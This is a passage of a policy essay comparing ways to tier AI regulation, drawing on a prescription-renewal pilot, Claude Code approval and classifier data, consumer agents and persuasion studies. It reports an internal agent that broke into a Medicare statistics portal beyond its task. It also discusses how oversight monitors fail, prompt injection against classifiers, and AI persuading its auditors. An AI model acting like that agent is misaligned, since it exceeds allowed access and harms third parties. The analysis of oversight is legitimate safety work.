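| Level and role | What the recruiter does | Nearest IMDRF degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Runs the search herself and asks the agent for help, such as CV summaries | Non-autonomous |
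| 2. Collaborator | Divides the work with the agent, and can edit its part or take it over | Non-autonomous or supervised |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback while the agent plans and does the screening | Supervised |
| 4. Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs a signature for a consequential action | Conditionally autonomous, but non-autonomous for the actions she signs |
| 5. Observer | Can read a log and use an emergency off-switch | Supervised if she is watching, otherwise autonomous |

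The two scales disagree most about approval. On the IMDRF's scale, an output that waits for a signature has the lowest degree of autonomy. Feng and colleagues put an agent whose user only signs at level 4, their second-highest, because the user has no part in planning or doing the work. They ask how designers can keep that user engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping", and observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one that needs none. Their warning is fair, given how many errors the clinicians missed in most of the experiments. But an approver who checks carefully can still stop most errors, and level 4 does not distinguish her from one who signs everything.

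The scales also differ in how much weight they give an off-switch. The IMDRF calls an agent's output supervised if an observer is watching and can stop the agent. Feng and colleagues rank the same arrangement as the most autonomous. Their ranking makes more sense for the hiring agent, which could send 900 emails before the recruiter found the off-switch.

Neither scale measures how much damage an agent can do. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act, including through tools. An agent with access to a payroll system may be dangerous even if it often asks for advice, while a program that can only use a calculator may be harmless even if it runs all day without supervision. Legal tiers based on either scale would need a separate measure of severity, like the one in the 2014 grid.

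The test that Feng and colleagues propose for an agent's level also has a problem. A tester would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add user involvement until it reached a target score. The more help the agent needed, the lower its level would be. An agent that never consults anyone and often fails would thus be rated less autonomous than a competent one, even though it acts just as directly and is, for a regulator, the more dangerous of the two.

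### The AI Act's fit with agents

The AI Act classes a system by its intended purpose, but the same general-purpose agent may both screen job applicants and order stationery. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which *Regulating AI Agents* summarises, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses. The exclusion must appear throughout the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer doesn't help a vendor whose other materials suggest that recruiters could use the product.

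Even if a vendor consistently rules out hiring as a use of its agent, an employer might still use the agent for it. Under the 2026 amendment, a business that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must share documentation and technical access unless it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A small employer could then be responsible for the design of an agent it did not build, with no right to the vendor's help. Turning on automatic sending does not by itself change the agent's purpose, so it would not trigger these provisions.

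Article 14, the Act's oversight duty, requires that people be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. This is easiest to apply to a single output, such as a score that a recruiter can disregard. An agent may produce many outputs and send the rejections before the recruiter sees its final ranking, and it is unclear which of those outputs she was supposed to be able to override.

The text is somewhat broader than this wording alone, from which one could argue that the duty covers an output but not a chain of actions. The provisions on monitoring and stopping apply to the system's operation, and the Act defines outputs to include decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. A rejection email could fall within that definition.

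The more serious objection in *Regulating AI Agents* is that automatically shutting down an agent or undoing its actions may not work in practice. An automatic shutdown works only if someone can specify in advance which events should trigger it, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do harm that nobody listed. Undoing its actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, such as a backup containing a file the agent deleted, and an employer has no such state to restore after the agent has sent 900 emails.

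The Act also divides responsibility for oversight awkwardly. A provider must design for oversight and tell customers which measures to take. The customer must assign competent people and monitor the system, but *Regulating AI Agents* finds no clear duty for the customer to implement the provider's more complex measures. A provider could therefore build a good approval step that its customers never use.

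### An agent that renews prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state called it "autonomous AI" in Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the process:

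1. The patient creates an account, proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine.
2. The agent reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions.
3. It asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent medical events.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor.
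5. An approved renewal goes to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system.

The agent cannot start a new medicine or change a dose. What happens between steps 4 and 5 depends on when the patient joins. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

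Patient 251 therefore gets a more direct product than patient 250, even though the software and declared purpose are the same. For a serious condition, the agent would move from driving care (category II) to treating (category III) on the 2014 grid. On the IMDRF's newer scale, it would move from non-autonomous to conditionally autonomous, because it still refers difficult cases to a doctor. Its level on Feng and colleagues' scale might not change. They define the user as whoever makes the request, and the patient making it here has the same role whether or not a doctor reviews the renewal.

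A pharmacist still handles the prescription in every phase and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Later review is also more useful here than with an insulin pump. If a doctor spots a mistake a week into a 90-day supply, the patient can avoid most of the wrong doses. But in the last phase, doctors never look at 90% or more of renewals.

Utah made the pilot possible by agreeing not to enforce its licensing rules against the agent's renewals, or against a clinician whose only role is "being the named prescriber" and who has no direct contact with the patient. The agreement openly allows a doctor to be named on a prescription without having made any decision about it, whereas Cigna insisted that its doctors really reviewed the claims they signed.

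### How much the pilot can show

Some steps in the process carry more risk than others. If the agent misreads a label, the Surescripts check will probably catch the mistake, but there may be nothing to catch a patient's failure to mention a new kidney disease. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received, but not her laboratory results or a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug. A reviewing doctor who saw only the agent's notes would also miss the kidney disease.

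The office considered requiring access to patients' health records but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, while letting them decline both. It pointed out that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny, since a covering clinician may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. That comparison is reasonable, because a new system can improve on a careless one without being perfect. But the office also argued that requiring records would add little safety, partly because a doctor reviews every renewal in the first phase, and that reason no longer applies after patient 250.

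Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter of concern on 20 April, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wanted the pilot halted, and described the prescription renewals as taking place "without a doctor". However, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request about three months after launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

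By then nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. When its clinicians disagreed with the agent, Doctronic had rated the cases as posing between no risk and "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found weaknesses that a deliberate attacker might exploit, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

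Even if careful doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250 patients in the first phase, with one renewal each, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. If they still found none after 1,250 patients, the upper limit would be about 0.24%, or 240 dangerous renewals per 100,000.

The agreement also uses the rate at which doctors agree with the agent as a benchmark, but doesn't set a pass mark. If a doctor approved everything without reading it, the rate would be perfect and the case for removing the doctor would look strongest. The reported disagreements show that Doctronic's clinicians did not approve everything, but not how many errors they missed. The company could estimate that number by planting incorrect renewals for clinicians to review and stopping them before they reached a pharmacy.

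In its May memo, the office moves towards setting directness by how dangerous each drug is. The agreed list has about 190 medicines and excludes controlled substances and injections. It originally included flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, which the office proposed to remove. For the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, the office proposed that the agent ask about bleeding before every renewal and refer any patient who reports it to a doctor. Patients would also need current laboratory results and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. Low-risk medicines could still go straight to the pharmacy.

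The memo also covers liability for mistakes. In its terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot. Liability matters more as doctors withdraw, because the threat of a lawsuit is then one of the company's main reasons to find errors itself.

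### Federal regulators and research funders

Utah can waive only its own rules. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The FDA's exemption for decision support would be a poor fit for renewals that no doctor sees beforehand. By October 2026, Utah's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

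ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, has chosen a slower route for more ambitious agents. In January 2026 it launched a programme called ADVOCATE to develop agents for heart disease. The technology vendor hrimtech reports that they are meant to diagnose patients, propose treatment, and write or change prescriptions autonomously. The plan was to choose teams by June 2026 and obtain FDA authorisation within 39 months, around September 2029. Longer testing makes sense because these agents would do much more than renew existing prescriptions. There is also little clinical evidence to start from, since most of the studies that Fan and colleagues reviewed relied on public benchmarks, simulations, old patient data or small expert evaluations.

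The FDA has given a chatbot from RecovryAI its breakthrough designation, which can speed up review but does not authorise a product for sale. According to hrimtech, the chatbot checks on patients twice a day for 30 days after a joint replacement, answers their questions and alerts the care team to problems. On the IMDRF's newer scale, its answers would count as non-autonomous because the patient decides whether to follow them. If it wrongly tells a patient that a swollen leg is normal, she may decide not to call anyone, and her care team may not learn of the swelling in time.

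## How closely people check what agents do

Utah's agreement with Doctronic uses how often doctors agree with the agent as a benchmark. Developers of coding agents can collect a similar figure on a far larger scale, because their agents record the user's answer each time they ask for permission. Anthropic has published such figures for Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software.

### Approvals and interruptions

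Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

Many users had reduced how often they were asked for permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which in practice allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

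People also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

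Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single step such as running code or sending a message. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the data, so they had Claude classify each call. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% (roughly 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest ones (87%).

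The 73% is an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Being involved is also much less than approving the action. The 0.8% may understate lasting harm, since Anthropic could examine only isolated calls, and several reversible steps can together have an effect that nobody can undo. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can test a result before using it.

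All these figures come from one company's products. Anthropic also cites two outside studies from 2025. Sarkar found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that the agents businesses used tended to be simple and supervised by people.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. They may well, but the rate alone is also compatible with perfect review, because most requests are for routine commands, such as running a test, that a careful reviewer would approve too. Three programmers who each refused 30 of 1,000 requests would all have a 97% approval rate, even if they differed in how carefully they checked.

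| Programmer | Dangerous requests received | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Pass-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% | 0.97 |
| Refuses only what would slow her down | 10 | 0 | 30 | 97% | 1 |

All three reviewers have the same approval rate, although one stops every dangerous command and another stops none. As with the recruiters and their hiring score, rarer errors make it harder to tell a perfect reviewer from one who reads nothing.

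The 39% figure for rejected plans suggests that people read the plans. It doesn't prove that they are better at spotting danger in plans, because a user may reject one when she prefers another approach.

Measuring the pass-through rate, *p*, takes planted errors, like those in the clinician experiments.

### Planted dangerous commands

Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the investigators replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed.

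The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, which makes *p* about 0.86, slightly above the highest upper limit in the clinician experiments. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a program that decides whether to allow each of the agent's actions. The published counts imply this breakdown.

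| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands, so its *p* was 0.11. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have stopped only six more, and users would have had to answer a request for every command.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default reviewer for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October the company announced a similar change for most of its other Claude apps.

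The experiment supported a change Anthropic wanted to make, and it has some weaknesses. Programmers might be more careful with their own files than with a test project, though they might also be more tired. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people would probably miss subtle ones more often. The announcement also gives no figure for how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's classifier is not that strict, since only about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block.

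Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because a model graded the harm and users chose their own settings, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

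The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. A classifier is particularly vulnerable to this because a trick that gets past it once may work against every user, whereas human reviewers differ from one another. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

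Replacing the user's approval with a classifier makes Claude Code more causally direct, but it also cut *p* from 0.86 to 0.11 in the planted test. A law that set duties by directness alone would put the classifier in the stricter tier, even though it stopped more dangerous commands than user approval did.

### Assistants with standing permission

With personal assistants, people who don't write software are starting to give agents standing permission. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. OpenAI has also enabled them by default for its large business customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Dots compete with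 Meta's Muse, which Forlini calls popular, and with a similar assistant from the startup Instinct.

A user can give a Dot a standing assignment, such as watching her internet bill. The Dot keeps working after she closes the app, and it may flag a price rise and look for a better deal (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). She chooses what it can do on its own and can pause it at any time (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*).

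OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to four settings for connected apps, depending on the account and the app:

- Always ask: ChatGPT asks before reading information or changing anything.
- Allow read actions: it reads freely but asks before making changes.
- Allow low-risk actions: it approves low-risk actions itself, while riskier ones may need the user's confirmation or be refused.
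- Allow all actions: it performs any supported action without asking, which OpenAI describes as carrying elevated risk.

With the low-risk setting, the user approves a category of actions without deciding what belongs in it. If the software wrongly treats sending a contract as low-risk, it won't ask her before sending one. Mistral, a French developer, offers a simpler choice in its Work assistant. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the assistant stops before it sends, posts or deletes anything, and the user can approve that one action or choose "Always allow" for the session.

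Some transactions still need the user's approval. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once she approves. Someone who sees one approval request a week may read it more carefully than a programmer reads the fiftieth in a session, so the coding figures may overstate *p* for these assistants. But the user knows less about how the agent reached its proposal, because it did the work while she was away.

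### The Medicare portal breach

Approval requests don't protect against an agent that goes beyond its task without asking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes such a case, based on documents that the Australian government released to parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

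The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

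OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and he disclosed it publicly on 23 September.

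Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report security incidents rapidly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. One was to consider reforming criminal law, possibly with a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

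Judged by its task, the agent would have ranked near the bottom of the medical scale, since research on spending only informs people. That ranking would have been too low because the agent could reach outside systems. People could not have approved every step across billions of runs, so any check before the break-in would have had to be automatic.

### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic argues that experienced users replace approval with supervision, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Whether this protects anyone better depends on two things. Let *q* be the share of wrong actions that the supervisor notices, and *s* the share of those that she can still stop or undo. Then

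*p* = 1 − *q* × *s*

Approving each command gave a *p* of 0.86 in the planted test, so supervision does better than that if *q* × *s* is more than about 0.14. A supervisor who notices half of the wrong actions and can reverse 80% of those has a *p* of 0.6. One who notices a fifth of them and can reverse half of those has a *p* of 0.9, which is worse than the testers did. If the agent has sent an email to a customer, *s* is close to zero however quickly the supervisor notices. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the breach within 54 days of its happening, but by then it was too late to prevent the intrusion.

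The interruption figures don't measure *q*. When users interrupted Claude Code, their most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. As with approvals, the interruption rate is weak evidence of how many errors people miss. Investigators could plant harmful actions in sessions that run without approval and count how many the users stop in time.

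Human attention is likely to be the weak point in overseeing agents. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but he reviews each item when the work affects other teams.

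That engineer's compromise may be better than approving everything or only watching. If people had to approve only irreversible actions, and Anthropic's figure of 0.8% held, they would see one request for every 125 they see now. A classifier could check the rest. Seeing fewer requests would probably make people more careful, since testers became less careful as requests accumulated. It would not be enough by itself, because even early in a session the testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands. The software would also have to recognise which actions were irreversible.

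Agents can share some of this work by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses help when the agent is unsure, but they don't protect against mistakes it makes confidently.

Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from this advice, but its planted test supports the advice, at least for coding. It suggests that policymakers ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene effectively. This standard has the same weakness as COCIR's definition of oversight, which requires only that a professional be able to review an output. An engineer with four sessions open can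 stop any of them, but may be looking at only one when something goes wrong in another.

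## Tiering by stakes, capability or developer instead

If people seldom check an AI system's outputs carefully, regulators may do better to set obligations according to the stakes of the task, the capability of the model or the size of its developer.

### The stakes of the use

The EU's AI Act places most of its obligations on high-risk systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, these are AI in regulated products and systems that providers intend for use in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

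The Act aims to protect safety and fundamental rights, and a wrong asylum decision can ruin a life whether software or an official made it. Directness matters mainly in marginal cases, such as the exemption for minor tasks. The item on elections also includes a small directness test, covering systems meant to influence how people vote but not campaign-organising tools whose outputs voters never see directly.

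In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue against use-based rules on the grounds that legislators cannot foresee how a general-purpose model will be used and that such rules burden far too many people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI decisions that materially affect access to jobs and services. Social media algorithms decide who sees a job advertisement, so an employer might have needed an assessment just to post one. Some dangers also arise in training, and a model's users can do little about them. An employer, for example, has no good way to find out whether a model has learned to deceive people.

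### Medical AI and the technology inside it

Medical device law also bases its tiers largely on use, and Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that AI does not belong under it. The FDA sorts devices into categories mainly by intended use and medical condition, with little regard to technology, and the category determines the class. Only 16 of the 1,247 AI devices Kim counted (1.3%) were in class III, compared with 22% of all devices that went through FDA premarket review from 2016 to 2024. Software that analyses snoring and software that assesses strokes are both in class II.

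About 96% of the AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Kim accepts this for simple physical devices, since much of a catheter's behavior can be predicted from its diameter and shape. But two neural networks with the same design can behave differently after training. In a review that Kim cites, 70 of 86 radiology systems performed worse on data from outside their development sets.

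Kim considers three reforms. Congress could let an AI device claim equivalence only if it performs at least as well as the older product on recent, independent data. The FDA could regulate medical AI as a drug, because researchers have to learn the effects of both by testing them. Or the agency could open a new centre for medical AI, which Kim prefers because future systems may resemble neither drugs nor devices.

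The case for more testing is strong, but technology alone is a poor basis for tiers. Kim would presume higher risk whenever a device's function depends on a machine-learned model, including the snoring software, but would treat simple linear models much like ordinary software. Epic's original sepsis model was a logistic regression, which is close to linear, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in Michigan.

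One of Kim's examples, the radiotherapy system RayStation, raises the question of directness again. It reads scans, plans the treatment and directs a proton beam at the tumour. Kim asks whether a doctor who clicks an "execute treatment" button takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. Neither a drug trial nor a new centre would settle this without evidence of how often doctors find the errors in such plans.

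### Training compute as a measure of capability

Regulators of general-purpose models usually estimate capability from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Caputo (2025) gives three reasons: more compute has roughly predicted more capability, governments can track the resources that training requires, and only large companies can afford the biggest training runs, so small firms and users avoid the regulatory burden.

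The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold because of their capabilities, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10²⁶, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that New York's law also requires more than $100 million in compute costs.

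Under all these laws, a model is in the same tier whether it answers students' questions or controls an insulin pump.

Compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, though its training compute was probably well below the usual thresholds. Models of this kind also do better with more time on a question, so a company could train one with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American threshold, and then improve its results by letting it run for longer. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the compute that produced artificial training data.

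Legislators could base tiers directly on dangerous abilities. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities, at a time when the public depends on developers to find them.

### The developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. In their sample text, the rules cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion in a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. Its duties could range from publishing its safety tests to undergoing inspections like those at nuclear plants. They argue a spending threshold would need fewer updates than a technical one, since companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

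They compare AI developers to banks, where bad management can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Some of the risks they list, such as a spy stealing a company's research or an employee sabotaging its safety systems, have little to do with any particular model. The Medicare breach also supports their case, because the agent was an internal OpenAI system and rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would not have covered it.

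Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast banks with drugs, which do not usually become riskier after they leave the factory. Kim thinks drug law might suit medical AI. Both views can be right, because medical AI models are currently "locked" after training, while the developer of a general model may keep changing it and the software around it.

The main weakness of this approach, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, is that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller companies. They admit they have no very good answer if models well behind the frontier can help people build biological weapons. They also don't try to cover narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims.

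The three American state laws base obligations on both compute and company size. All three place heavier obligations on developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Illinois, any frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Developers above the revenue threshold must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and Skadden notes that they need an independent audit every year.

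Revenue is an odd measure of danger, since a laboratory that spent $2 billion on research but had only $100 million in sales would avoid the heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

A tier also protects people only as much as its obligations do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

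### When information does the harm

The strongest objection to tiers based on directness is that a system can do great harm just by informing people. The clearest case is dangerous technical knowledge. If someone who wants to cause an epidemic asks a chatbot for help, the chatbot takes no action and the user still has to make many decisions before anyone falls ill, so the answer gets the lowest possible score for directness. But those decisions protect nobody, because the user wants the harm to happen.

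The formula for expected harm also fails here, because it counts wrong outputs that get past a reviewer. In this case the dangerous answer is a correct one, so improving the chatbot's accuracy would make it more dangerous.

Rare bad outcomes can matter when a system has many users. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in a million is with a would-be attacker, and that in one in a thousand of those, the chatbot's help enables an attack that would not otherwise have happened. A billion conversations would then lead to one attack, which could kill many people.

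Persuasion is a different problem because the person who is supposed to judge the output is also the person it is meant to influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

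The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

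In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Each participant decided freely whether to give, so on the medical scale the AI only informed them, even though it changed what many of them did.

Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less when people act straight away, as the donors did.

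*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

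The study concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into persuasive conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that the abilities seen in experiments have not shown up in the real world. A 1-point shift could still decide a close vote if a popular chatbot had the same effect on all its users. But on present evidence, persuasion is a weaker reason than dangerous knowledge to regulate systems that only inform.

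Training compute would not reliably identify the most persuasive systems either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models beat standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, limiting speed and length reduced the AI's effect by about 4 points, although training compute was unchanged.

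### The question that directness can answer

A defender of directness can reply that it helps decide how much a deployer should have to prove before removing a human check, and that it was never meant to measure everything an AI system might do.

Suppose a purchasing agent proposes the wrong item in 4% of orders, and a buyer approves each order. If the buyer stops a quarter of the mistakes, 3% of orders are still wrong, so the company should have to get the agent's error rate down to 3% before removing her. If she stops nine in ten, it should have to get the rate down to 0.4%. The better the buyer is at catching mistakes, the lower the agent's error rate should have to be. The agent's training compute and its developer's revenue don't help calculate that rate.

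The biology chatbot's user was never there to protect the public, so there is no comparable check to remove. Regulators therefore can't use directness to decide what the chatbot's developer should have to prove about dangerous answers.

This reply works only if a low directness score reduces just the duties that a human check can replace. It does not justify a full exemption for software that only informs. The US exemption for decision support comes close to that, but it covers only medical software for professionals, and a general version would exempt the chatbot.

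Persuasion also creates a problem for the reply, because an AI system can influence the person checking it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that a system with the wrong goals could persuade its auditors. Even without such goals, a purchasing agent that writes the justification for each order might raise its pass-through rate by including more claims than the buyer can verify.

### Ranking four systems

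Four examples show how much the choice of basis matters:

- A chatbot answers biology questions. A large AI company developed both the chatbot and its model, which is above the American compute threshold.
- A sepsis alert, based on a small statistical model, tells hospital staff which patients to examine.
- A purchasing agent orders office supplies without asking. A start-up built it on the same large model as the chatbot.
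- An automatic thermostat with a small model heats an ordinary home.

In the table, 1 is the strictest treatment and an equals sign marks a tie. The ranking by stakes follows the AI Act's high-risk rules, assuming the alert needs assessment by a notified body and the chatbot and the agent are not intended for high-risk uses. The ranking by developer follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test.

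| System | Directness | Stakes of the use | Training compute | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology chatbot | 4 | 2= | 1= | 1 |
| Sepsis alert | 3 | 1 | 3= | 2= |
| Purchasing agent | 1= | 2= | 1= | 2= |
| Thermostat | 1= | 2= | 3= | 2= |

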